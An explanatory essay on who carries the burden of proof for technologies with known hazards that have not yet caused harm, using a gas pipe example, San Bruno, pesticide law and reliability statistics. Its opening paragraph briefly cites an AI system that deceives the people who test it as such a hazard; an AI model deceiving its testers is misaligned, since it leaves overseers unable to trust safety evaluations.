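# Burden of proof for the safety of technologies with known hazards that have not yet caused harm

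## What does it mean to carry the burden of proof for a hazard that has not yet caused harm?

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle a question. Most people know it from criminal trials, but safety law needs it too, above all for technologies that stay in use despite a known hazard that has not yet caused an accident. Examples include a gas pipe with a weak seam, a car part that degrades with age, and an AI system that deceives the people who test it. Whether such a technology may stay in use often depends on whether the regulator has to show that harm will come or the operator has to show that it will not.

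Suppose a company runs a gas pipe under a town. The builders bent steel plate into a tube and welded the edges together, and the company knows that this weld, the seam, is weaker than the steel around it. The pipe has not leaked in forty years, but a regulator wants the company to lower the pressure until it has tested the seam. The regulator's engineer expects the seam to split one day, as the seam of a gas pipeline did in San Bruno, California, in 2010. The company's engineer expects it never to split. A judge finds them equally convincing, so the decision depends on who carries the burden of proof. The pressure stays where it is if the regulator has to show that the seam will fail, and comes down if the company has to show that it will hold.

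### Hazards, risks and missing accidents

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who write technical standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, so a condition or property that could cause harm is a hazard even if it never has. The British product safety regulator, OPSS, uses the same definition of a hazard and applies it to substances, processes and premises as well as products. By this definition, the weak seam was a hazard from the day the pipe went into the ground, even though it has caused no harm in forty years.

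Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. The probability depends on who is exposed, how likely the dangerous event is, and what anyone can do to avoid or limit the damage. For the pipe, these are how many people live above it, how likely the seam is to split, and how fast the company can close a valve. So both sides can agree about the hazard and still disagree widely about the risk.

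ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tie what is tolerable to the current values of society. The guide also warns that the public tends to take "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. Testing the steel cannot determine what level of risk is tolerable, so someone has to set that level before a company can prove that its pipe meets it.

A precursor is an observed condition or event that would be one step in a path to an accident, such as a growing crack found during an inspection. Usage varies between fields. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) reports that some people count only the events just before an accident as precursors, while others include shifts in an organisation's culture. It reserves "near miss" for a sequence that stopped one event short of an accident.

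*Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (Corcoran, 2004) describes an accident as a precursor, plus whatever would make it worse, minus whatever was holding it back. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded, hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings in its boosters' joints on earlier launches. Those shuttles survived because the launch days were not cold enough to turn the leaks into a disaster. Concorde had about half a dozen recorded takeoffs with debris on the runway, burst tyres or both before the one that killed people. Corcoran picked these cases because they ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often such a run ends harmlessly. They do show that harm can be possible even when none has been seen. A pipe may have held because its seam is strong enough, or because no surge of pressure has yet been large enough to split it.

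Engineers look at anomalies as well as accident counts. Risk models often use historical or generic failure statistics, and *An Accident Precursor Analysis Process Tailored for NASA Space Systems* recommends checking the models against anomalies in the actual system, because anomalies provide information about that system's failure mechanisms.

### This pipe, or pipes like it

The company in the invented case knows that its own seam is weak. Often people know only that pipes of the same make and decade have split elsewhere, and nobody has inspected the pipe in question.

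The European Court of Justice considered such a hazard in a case about heart devices. According to Reuters' *EU court rules Boston Scientific must pay pacemaker replacement surgery* (2015), the maker's German arm told doctors in 2005 that a sealing component in its pacemakers might degrade and drain the battery early, and recommended that they consider replacing the devices. The law firm Michelmores puts the group's chance of failure at 17 to 20 times the normal one, though any particular patient's pacemaker might have been sound. The court ruled that when products of one group or production series have a potential defect, a court may class any one of them as defective without proof that the particular unit has the defect. DAC Beachcroft, another law firm, notes that the judges relied on the function of the devices and the vulnerability of the patients, who may expect particularly high safety.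 It is much less clear whether the same reasoning would apply to a pipe or a kitchen appliance.

The difference between knowing that a type of pipe is prone to bad seams and knowing that a particular pipe has one matters for the burden of proof because inspection costs money. Someone must dig to expose the pipe, run an instrument through it or load it beyond its working pressure. If a regulator must prove that a pipe is flawed before ordering an inspection, the evidence needed to justify the order may never be gathered. Letting the regulator rely on knowledge of the type avoids this problem, but it burdens some companies whose pipes are sound.

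### Two burdens and a standard

New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* quotes a law dictionary to explain that one side loses when there is no evidence, or "when the answer is simply too difficult to find". The burden of proof covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince whoever decides, and the side that carries it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

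Andrew Ondecko, who had mined coal for 31 years, claimed benefits for black lung disease. The official who heard the claim found each side's evidence equally good, and Ondecko won because the Labor Department's "true doubt" rule resolved ties in the worker's favor. The courts then struck down the rule, with the U.S. Supreme Court ruling in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies decide cases, puts the burden of persuasion on whoever asks for an order unless another statute provides otherwise. Ondecko therefore lost the award even though there was no new medical evidence.

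His case also involved a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion the law assumes until someone produces enough evidence against it. If a miner had the disease and had worked in the mines for at least ten years, the law presumed that the work had caused it. A pipeline rule could likewise treat every seam of a certain make as unsound until the company produces a test result.

The two duties can fall on different sides. *Key Points*, a section of an evidence treatise, gives the example of self-defence, where in some places the accused must first produce evidence of it and the prosecution must then disprove it. In the pipe example, suppose the regulator must produce evidence first. If it has only a suspicion, the case ends without the judge considering the seam. If it can point to splits in pipes of the same make, the company has to answer. If the judge is still undecided after that, the side with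 the burden of persuasion loses.

The standard of proof is the strength of evidence that the side carrying the burden needs in order to win. American civil courts mostly require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely than not to be true. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which EBSCO's *Burden of proof* equates with roughly 90 to 95 percent certainty. Suppose that after hearing everyone, the judge puts the chance that the seam fails within ten years at 30 percent.

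| Who must show it | What they must show | How strongly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The seam will fail within ten years | More likely than not | Pressure stays |
| Company | The seam will hold for ten years | More likely than not | Pressure stays |
| Company | The seam will hold for ten years | 95 percent sure | Pressure comes down |
| Regulator | The chance of failure within ten years is above 1 percent | More likely than not | Pressure comes down |

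Moving the burden from the regulator to the company changed nothing in the second row. If the judge's probability of failure is *p* and the standard of proof is *s*, a regulator with the burden wins only if *p* is above *s*. A company with the burden wins only if 1 − *p* is above *s*, which means *p* must be below 1 − *s*. With *s* at 50 percent, the two rules give different results only at an exact tie, though real evidence seldom yields an exact figure, and a judge may call a wide range of cases a tie when nobody has tested the seam. With *s* at 95 percent, the rules give different results whenever *p* is between 5 and 95 percent, which is where most uncertainty lies. In the last row, the regulator keeps the burden and still wins because it now has to prove a chance of failure rather than the failure itself.

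### Five choices in every rule

Any rule about a known hazard has to settle what triggers it, who must show what, how strong the evidence must be, who judges it, and what happens before a decision is made. US pesticide law, which covers products already on sale, illustrates all five choices.

Until Congress changed the law in 1964, a manufacturer could insist on registering a pesticide "under protest" even if the government thought it dangerous. The product stayed on the market, and the government had to prove that it broke the law. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Leventhal (1977) wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that, since the change, any substantial question of safety had been enough to trigger a notice of cancellation, and that the manufacturer must then prove the product safe. The maker of the pesticides heptachlor and chlordane had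 argued that the agency bore the burden. Leventhal answered that Congress did not mean the public to bear the risk of uncertainty, and that the manufacturer has, or should have, the relevant information.

Under the federal regulation *Order of proceeding and burden of proof* (eCFR, as of August 2026), whoever wants a registration cancelled must first produce evidence for an affirmative case, but whoever defends the registration bears the ultimate burden of persuasion. A manufacturer therefore need not answer an accusation made without evidence.

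The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may suspend sales during the dispute if it finds an "imminent hazard". In *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1975), the D.C. Circuit required only a substantial likelihood of serious harm to health for such a finding. An administrative law judge conducts the hearing. In the heptachlor case, the head of the EPA, who had issued the suspension notice, then made the final decision. Companies have reason to dislike that arrangement, but the courts can review the decision.

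The fifth choice can undo the other four, because a manufacturer that carries the burden of persuasion but goes on selling while the case runs has little reason to hurry. In December 1970 the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, asked the EPA to suspend two other pesticides, aldrin and dieldrin, at once. In March 1971 the agency issued notices of cancellation over "a substantial question" of safety, as Leventhal quoted it in an earlier opinion. It declined to suspend all uses in the meantime, and the D.C. Circuit reviewed that decision in *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1972). A suspension followed, and the court upheld it in April 1975, more than four years after the request. The timetable for heptachlor and chlordane was much tighter. EPA's *Train Stops Manufacture of Heptachlor/Chlordane, Cites Imminent Cancer Risk* gives a limit of 40 hearing days, with 10 more if necessary,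 and then 17 days for a recommendation and a final decision.

*Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) proposes that agencies impose a moratorium on a risky new technology and organise experiments while it lasts. Its examples are fracking, e-cigarettes and autonomous vehicles. The regulator would arrange for the evidence to be gathered, and the company would bear the cost of waiting for it.

### Before use, during use, after harm

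Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, contrasts two ways of regulating risks before an injury reaches court. Under what he calls screening, a company needs approval before first use, and the agency may refuse simply because it does not know enough. The company pays for the tests and the delay. If testing a pesticide costs $20 million and the maker stands to earn $19 million, the maker will not submit it, however harmless it is. For things already in use, agencies mostly set standards, and a firm can carry on until the agency has gathered its evidence and acted, so delay benefits the firm. Huber sees a wide gap between "acceptably safe" and "unacceptably hazardous". Screening keeps a product in that gap off the market, while standards let it stay in use.

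Huber, a critic of screening, argues that it keeps out new products that might be safer than the old ones, and that legislators overlook this harm because the people affected do not know what they have lost. His argument also bears on the precautionary principle, which Sunstein (2003) glosses as avoiding steps that create a risk of harm until safety has been established. Huber's argument explains well why legislators go easy on an old pipe. Refusing a permit deprives the town of a pipe it never had, while closing one after forty years leaves houses cold. But closing the pipe does this harm because the town depends on gas, and that dependence does not make the pipe's seam any stronger.

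A product's age doesn't have to decide who carries the burden either. Pesticide law puts the burden of persuasion on the manufacturer even after years of sales. But a regulator that demands proof while a product is in use needs to provide for the people who rely on it. When the EPA suspended heptachlor and chlordane, it pointed to substitutes for the same general uses. Stocks already in circulation were harder to deal with. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit upheld the suspension but told the agency to reconsider letting people use them up. In the invented case, the town has only one pipe and no substitute, so the regulator asks for lower pressure and a test before it raises closure.

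Under liability, the injured person sues after the harm and must show the injury and its cause. Courts do not compensate what Huber calls "the neighbors your dog doesn't bite", so for forty years nobody above the pipe has had a claim. The threat of a future claim may still make the company careful. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the full harm, whether victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. The company knows its own seam best, which favours liability, but an explosion under a town could cost more than the company owns, which favours regulation. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that either can be the better choice, and that using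 both is generally better than relying on one.

A producer can be liable even before an accident happens. In the pacemaker case, according to EU Law Radar, the European court also counted the cost of surgery to replace a suspect device as damage the producer must pay for, so a claim could succeed even if the old pacemaker had never failed.

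## How much does a record without accidents prove?

The company with the weak seam will tell the judge that its pipe has run for forty years without a leak. That record is evidence of safety, and it is long enough to rule out a pipe that splits about once every five years, but not one that splits about once every fifteen.

### The rule of three

Suppose a device does the same job *n* times, and each time it has the same probability *p* of failing, whatever happened before. It gets through one job with probability 1 − *p*, and through all *n* jobs with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high *p* makes a clean record unlikely, so a clean record counts against a high *p*. The usual cut-off is the value of *p* that would produce a clean record only one time in twenty:

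(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure probability. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *n* is large, *p* is small and ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the exact formula gives 0.0099 and the shortcut gives 0.01, or one failure in 100 trials. The shortcut is less accurate after ten trials, when it gives 30 percent and the exact formula gives 26 percent.

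A pipe runs continuously, so time in service replaces the number of trials. If ruptures come at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of none in *T* years is e^(−λ*T*). Setting that to 0.05 gives an upper bound on λ of about 3/*T*. Thirty similar pipes that each run for ten years without a rupture give 300 pipeline-years and a bound of 0.01 ruptures per pipeline-year, or one per pipe per century. For the invented pipe, *T* is 40 and the bound is 0.075 ruptures a year. A pipe with that rate has a 53 percent chance of rupturing within the next ten years.

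The true failure rate may be well below this bound, or even zero. Forty clean years are no evidence that the pipe is dangerous, but they leave a wide range of failure rates possible. In one version of the invented case, the regulator won if it could prove that the chance of failure within ten years was above 1 percent. To rule out a chance that high, the company would need about 3,000 clean pipeline-years.

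### Failures too rare to wait for

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. The calculation treats every mile as a separate trial with the same chance of a death and, to get the lowest possible figure, assumes that the cars never kill anyone. They would then have to drive 275 million miles to show this level of safety with 95 percent confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

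Real cars will have some fatal crashes, and measuring their rate to within 20 percent requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars. By 2015 Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles without a death, but cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would have had a nearly 99 percent chance of doing the same.

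Injury rates take fewer miles to test because injuries are more common than deaths. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough, although two of the Google cars' crashes had already injured someone. A large fleet on public sale could collect miles much faster than a hundred test cars, but everyone else on the road would bear the risk in the meantime.

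The length of the record required also depends on the confidence level. At 50 percent confidence the 3 in the rule of three becomes 0.7, and at 99 percent it becomes 4.6. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50 percent for vehicle components, while 95 and 99 percent are common elsewhere. The record required at 99 percent is more than six times as long as at 50 percent, so a rule that requires a clean record without naming a confidence level doesn't establish how long the record must be.

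Aviation has a much harder target of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend this target as reasonable because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But by the rule of three, showing that a system meets the target takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for a single system running continuously.

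NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), using a slightly different test in which engineers run copies of a system until one fails. They assumed that the chance of failure per input never changes, and required a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for a failure is 114,155 years with ten copies and still 114 years with 10,000. They add that fault-tolerant systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

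Fixing bugs along the way doesn't help much. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from six programs whose failure rates fell as programmers removed bugs, and assumed that the trend would continue. On that assumption, finding the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The bugs that cause frequent failures are found first, so the remaining ones rarely cause failures and are hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

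Systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that 1.32 years of testing would be enough for a program that handles one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second. Computers have become much faster since then, which makes huge simulated tests possible. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, point out that such tests raise doubts about the simulation and about whatever decides if an answer was correct. They also object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit on what anyone can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for.

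Regulators have dealt with this gap in different ways. The standard for airliner software at the time set no numerical targets for software errors and relied on good practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of the assurance needed. British nuclear regulators assumed in their guidance that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however well it had been made, so a plant that needed a lower failure rate had to have a separate backup. The British approach seems sounder because it requires a change to the plant when testing can't show that the software is reliable enough.

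### What prior knowledge adds

Unlike the rule of three, which uses only the record, a Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then updates it with the record. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who knows nothing about the rate and gives every value equal weight. After *T* years without a failure, this observer's probability that the system survives another *t* years is *T*/(*T* + *t*). The observer would therefore give a pipe that has gone forty years without a failure an even chance of going forty more.

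This is closer to what the judge needs, because it gives a probability that the seam will hold for the next ten years, which is 40/50, or 80 percent. The company's record alone is enough if it must show that the seam will more likely than not hold, but if it must make the judge 95 percent sure, it would need 190 clean years.

| Clean pipeline-years | 95 percent upper bound on ruptures a year | Chance of a rupture within ten years at that bound | Chance of a rupture within ten years, starting with equal weights |
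|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.075 | 53 percent | 20 percent |
| 300 | 0.01 | 9.5 percent | 3.2 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 1 percent | 0.3 percent |

Littlewood and Strigini call the equal-weight prior rather unrealistic, since people nearly always know something about the system beforehand. The company may have samples of the steel, inspection reports and the histories of other pipes of the same make. This evidence can raise or lower the estimated risk far more than a few extra years without an accident. If pipes of the same make have split elsewhere, the prior should give more weight to high failure rates than one based on ignorance.

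A prior cannot make up for a lack of evidence, though. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and its maker wants to claim that it has an even chance of surviving a million more. An observer who accepts the claim must have put the chance at about 46 percent before the test began, so the thousand hours added only about four percentage points. In the invented case, the two engineers could likewise study the same forty years and still disagree. A judge who adopts the company's prior has largely decided the case, so the company should have to show what that prior is based on.

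A good track record with earlier products is weaker evidence for a new product's safety than it seems. If a method has produced *n* successes in *n* attempts, and the observer knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes in ten attempts therefore give about 92 percent. Even this figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Starting out certain is worse than starting with a weak prior, because an engineer who assigns zero probability to a seam splitting cannot raise that figure by Bayes' rule, even after finding a crack.

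### When a clean record misleads

All these formulas assume that the failure rate and the conditions of use stay the same, that units fail independently, and that people notice and record failures. Any of these assumptions can be false while the record still shows no accidents.

Some defects grow over time. If a crack in a pipe lengthens a little every year, forty years without an accident are mostly evidence about a stronger pipe than the one in the ground today, and the risk may be highest when the record is longest. By the time the damage at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio was discovered in 2002, nozzles on the reactor vessel had cracked and the vessel's head had degraded. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) puts the resulting increase in the chance of core damage at 6 in 1,000, including the effect of other faults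 found at the plant.

A record without accidents also proves less when the conditions of use change. The space shuttle's O-rings had a record from warmer launches, which was little evidence that they would seal on a cold morning. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about software, whose reliability varies considerably from one user to another. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another. If the gas company raises the pressure, its forty years at the lower pressure become much weaker evidence of safety.

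Pooling records is a problem when the units share a flaw. Thirty pipes over ten years make 300 pipeline-years, but if the danger is a severe cold spell that would hit all the pipes at once, the company has observed only ten winters. The bound on the yearly chance of such a spell splitting the seams is then about 0.3, not 0.01.

Backups can also fail because of shared flaws. In February 1983, both of the breakers that should have automatically shut down a reactor at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to open. Operators shut it down by hand about three seconds later. Both breakers failed again three days afterwards. According to the NRC, the same part had jammed in each. If two breakers each fail once in 1,000 demands, they fail together once in a million demands when the failures are independent, but once in 1,000 when a single flaw causes them all.

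Testing may not reveal that failures are not independent. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions of a program that vote on each answer, where each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together only about three times in 10 billion hours. If they share flaws, two might fail together once in 10 million hours, more than 300 times as often. A hundred years of testing would still have a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failure. Butler and Finelli also report an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

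Finally, people may not report harm. Even car crashes often go unreported. Kalra and Paddock's correction for missing reports raises the injury rate of human drivers from 77 to 103 per 100 million miles, and the crash rate from 190 to 382. If people report only half of all failures, a record with no reported failures supports a bound of 6/*T* instead of 3/*T*. If nobody has looked for the harm, the record provides almost no evidence of safety.

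### Counting precursors

Accidents in a well-run industry may be too rare to give a useful count, but precursors, the events that could have led to accidents, are more common. In 1978 a review committee recommended that the NRC analyse precursors at nuclear plants as they occurred. The agency set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island damaged a reactor core, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

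Plant operators have to report certain events to the regulator. As NRC describes the process, a contractor screens 100 to 200 reports a year and discards about 85 percent. Analysts examine the rest, using a computer model of the plant where necessary. They enter what broke or was out of service, and the model calculates how likely the remaining steps to core damage were. If equipment was faulty but no accident sequence had started, the result is the increase in the chance of core damage while the fault lasted. If an event such as a loss of outside power had started one, the result is the chance that core damage would follow.

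An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is one in a million or more, though the threshold is higher for some shutdowns. If the result is one in 1,000 or more, the event is a "significant" precursor, which the agency reports to Congress. A known defect can therefore count as a precursor before it has had any effect, if it raises the chance of an accident enough.

In March 1978, an instrument power supply failed at the Rancho Seco nuclear plant in California. The reactor lost its main supply of feedwater, and a false reading led operators to think the steam generator still held enough water, so they were slow to turn on the emergency supply. The steam generator boiled dry. The NRC puts the chance of core damage at 30 percent, but the event does not appear in a list of accidents.

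Suppose an industry has 10 precursors a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning into an accident. It can expect 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 accidents a year, or 0.2 over twenty years. The chance that none of the 200 precursors turns into an accident is 0.999^200, or 82 percent. So the industry will most likely have a clean record after twenty years. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.15 accidents a year, fifteen times the true rate.

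Counting precursors gives a useful rate much sooner than counting accidents does. Measuring a rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 events, as in the calculation for driverless cars. This industry has that many precursors in less than ten years, but would take 9,600 years to have as many accidents.

The 1 in 1,000 figure is the weak point because it comes from a model. The NRC says that most of its plant models leave out fires and floods inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those separately, and no model can include a failure that nobody has thought of. The accident-free record is a useful check on the figure. Two hundred precursors without an accident count as 200 trials without a failure, so the rule of three puts the average chance of an accident per precursor below about 1.5 percent. If the true chance were 1 in 50, there would have been less than a 2 percent chance of twenty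 years without an accident.

Real precursors also differ greatly in how dangerous they are. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 10 precursors for 2024 and 74 for 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten years of the programme. Two of the 74 account for about 65 percent of the total risk, and the most recent significant precursor was at Davis-Besse in 2002. An industry could halve its precursors and hardly become safer if the serious ones remained. The count also depends on what gets reported. One of the 10 precursors in 2024 came from an inspection finding for which the operator had issued no event report.

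In a dispute about a known hazard, a regulator can use precursor analysis as evidence of risk before anyone has been hurt. The company can also use it to support a claim of safety if its own faults were many steps from an accident.

### Loading a system beyond its working conditions

People can learn from a precursor only after it happens. A proof test provides evidence without waiting for one, by deliberately loading a system beyond its working conditions, so a pass shows that it has a safety margin. Pipeline operators, for example, fill a pipe with water and raise the pressure above its normal operating level.

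Suppose the invented pipe works at a pressure of 100 units and has never gone above 105. Its forty years of use show that the seam could withstand 105. If a surge to 115 comes once a century on average, the pipe had a 67 percent chance of going those forty years without one. If the seam held for a few hours in a test at 125, that would show that it can withstand such a surge now and could lose some strength before an ordinary surge could split it. If engineers know how fast a crack grows, they can use that margin to work out when to test again.

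The test covers only the kind of load it applies. A seam that holds at 125 units may still fail when a digger hits it, and the result gets less useful as the pipe ages. But within those limits, the test provides a direct measurement without a long wait for rare conditions.

This reasoning works because engineers know what stresses a pipe, and because a seam that holds at 125 units will also hold at 110. Littlewood and Strigini explain that neither is normally true of software. It fails on particular combinations of events, and a program that survives a heavy load may fail on a light one. AI models seem to share the problem, so their developers depend heavily on counting test runs, with all the limits of the rule of three. Stress tests can still help programmers find bugs, but they don't establish a safety margin for a program as they do for a pipe.

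## When may a pipeline with a known defect stay in service?

A US gas pipeline with a known defect may stay in service if it can hold more than its legal maximum pressure and the operator rechecks it before that margin runs out. Until 2020, an operator could often assume that a flawed seam had this margin because it had not yet failed. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) relied on that assumption for a pipeline in San Bruno, California, that burst in 2010 and killed eight people.

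### How a pressure test buys time

A flaw in a pipe wall fails at a certain pressure, which is lower for longer and deeper flaws. Pipeline operators use a proof test called a pressure test, in which they fill the pipe with water and raise the pressure. Any flaw that would fail below the test pressure bursts, spilling water instead of burning gas, and the operator replaces that piece of pipe. The remaining flaws can withstand the test pressure at the time of the test, though not necessarily later.

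After a test or inspection, the safety margin shrinks as corrosion thins the wall and cracks grow by fatigue when the pressure rises and falls. The operator has to test or inspect the pipe again before the weakest remaining flaw can fail at the working pressure.

Suppose a pipe has a maximum allowable operating pressure (MAOP) of 400 psig, or pounds per square inch above the pressure of the air. A sound length of this pipe would burst at 1,000 psig. A long groove of corrosion weakens it in proportion to the groove's depth, so a groove halfway through the wall fails at 500 psig. Corrosion deepens the groove by 0.5 percent of the wall thickness a year, which lowers its failure pressure by 5 psi a year. The worst groove that could have survived the test will then fail at the MAOP after

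(test pressure − MAOP) / yearly loss of strength

A test at 1.25 times the MAOP, or 500 psig, gives (500 − 400)/5 = 20 years. A test at 1.5 times the MAOP, or 600 psig, gives 40 years. In practice the operator has less time, because US rules have long required immediate repair once a flaw's predicted failure pressure falls to 1.1 times the MAOP, or 440 psig here.

| Evidence of strength | Deepest groove that could remain | Years until it would fail at 440 psig | Years until it would fail at 400 psig |
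|---|---|---|---|
| Test at 600 psig | 40 percent of the wall | 32 | 40 |
| Test at 500 psig | 50 percent of the wall | 12 | 20 |
| No test, but the pipe has run at 400 psig | 60 percent of the wall | 0 | 0 |

The untested pipe may have a large margin too, but its years of service at 400 psig are no evidence of one.

The intervals also depend on how fast the groove deepens. If it deepens twice as fast, a pipe tested at 500 psig needs repair after six years, so reassessing it after seven would be too late. Seven years is the longest interval that the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which regulates US pipelines, generally allows between reassessments in high-consequence areas, the places where a rupture would do the most harm (PHMSA, *Pipeline Safety*, 2019).

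Cracks weaken a pipe at an uneven rate. *Evaluating the Stability of Manufacturing and Construction Defects in Natural Gas Pipelines* (Kiefner, 2007) calculates how long fatigue would take to break a pipe, using the pressure history of the most heavily cycled of three gas pipelines. The starting flaw is halfway through the wall and just short enough to survive a pressure test. The pipe would last 111 years after a test at 1.25 times the operating pressure, 45 years after a test at 1.1 times, and 23 years after a test at 1.04 times. If the pressure rose 5 percent above the operating pressure once a year, the pipe would last 96 years after the 1.25 test and 24 years after the 1.1 test. After the 1.04 test, the flaw would fail the first time the pressure rose that high.

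Kiefner also cites a survey of 31 operators with 37,000 miles of pipe tested to at least 1.25 times the operating pressure. None had seen an original manufacturing defect cause a rupture after such a test. The rule of three also limits what this accident-free record can show, but here the physics gives an independent reason to expect such a record.

A test can also damage a flaw without bursting it, so that the flaw later fails at a lower pressure than it survived in the test. Kiefner estimates that the chance of such a failure at the operating pressure is 1 in 18 after a test at 1.04 times that pressure, 1 in 2,200 at 1.1 times, and 1 in 109 trillion at 1.25 times. The last figure deserves little trust, because Kiefner fitted a curve to 47 measurements in which the largest drop in failure pressure was 60 psi, and extended it to a drop of 359 psi. But the measured drops are a good reason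 to avoid very small margins between test and operating pressure.

Pressure tests help with defects in the seam that runs along a pipe, because internal pressure is the force that pulls the seam apart. They don't help with every defect. Welds that join one length of pipe to the next usually fail because the soil moves, and some hard spots in the steel crack only after hydrogen reaches them.

### San Bruno

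At about 6:11 p.m. on 9 September 2010, a 30-inch gas pipe called Line 132 ruptured in a residential part of San Bruno. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter to the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the rupture left a crater 72 feet long and threw a 28-foot piece of pipe, weighing about 3,000 pounds, 100 feet to the south. The gas caught fire, destroyed 38 homes and damaged 70. Eight people died, and PHMSA counts 51 injured.

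PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the gas. Mechanics had to close the valves on either side of the break by hand. The rules let operators decide whether they needed valves that could close automatically or by remote control. In 2006, after state auditors criticised PG&E for not considering such valves, a company memorandum concluded that they would have "little or no effect" on human safety. The NTSB thought the rules gave operators little incentive to analyse the risk objectively.

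In 1956, PG&E relocated part of the line and installed a badly welded section with a visible defect in its seam. The defect grew over the years. On the day of the accident, poorly planned electrical work at the company's Milpitas Terminal raised the pressure, and the seam split. A gauge at a station further down the line read 386 psig just before the pressure collapsed, so the pipe probably failed below its maximum allowable operating pressure of 400 psig.

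PG&E's database listed the section as seamless pipe until the accident, so the company had no record of a seam to worry about. California's utility regulator had audited PG&E's integrity management plan, the programme for finding and repairing threats to its pipes, in 2005 and 2010. The regulator identified almost none of the problems that the NTSB later found, although many should have been easy to detect.

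An inspection tool that travels inside the pipe could have detected the defect, according to testimony at the NTSB's hearing. But Line 132, like many old pipes, could not take such a tool without major modifications. A pressure test was possible, and the NTSB concluded that it would probably have exposed the defective pipe.

### Why nobody tested the pipe

California began to require pressure tests of new pipelines in 1961, and the federal government followed in 1970. In areas as built-up as this part of San Bruno, the test pressure was 1.5 times the MAOP, so Line 132 would have been tested at 600 psig. Both governments exempted existing pipes. Under the federal exemption, known as the grandfather clause, operators could set an untested pipe's MAOP at the highest pressure it had run at between 1965 and 1970.

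The federal exemption appeared only in the final rule, so the public had no chance to comment on it. The Federal Power Commission had warned that thousands of miles of pipe installed before 1952 could not keep operating at their existing pressures under the proposed standard. This warning was a good reason to phase in the tests, but it did not show that the pipes were strong enough. The NTSB found no safety justification for the exemption. About 180,000 miles of gas transmission pipeline, more than half of the onshore total, predated the 1970 requirement, and PHMSA did not track how much of it relied on the exemption.

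The integrity management rules of 2003 created a second chance to find the flaw. PHMSA developed them after a liquid pipeline accident in Bellingham, Washington, killed three people in 1999 and a gas pipeline accident near Carlsbad, New Mexico, killed twelve in 2000. Operators had to identify and assess threats in high-consequence areas, which contain about 7 percent of the country's onshore gas transmission mileage.

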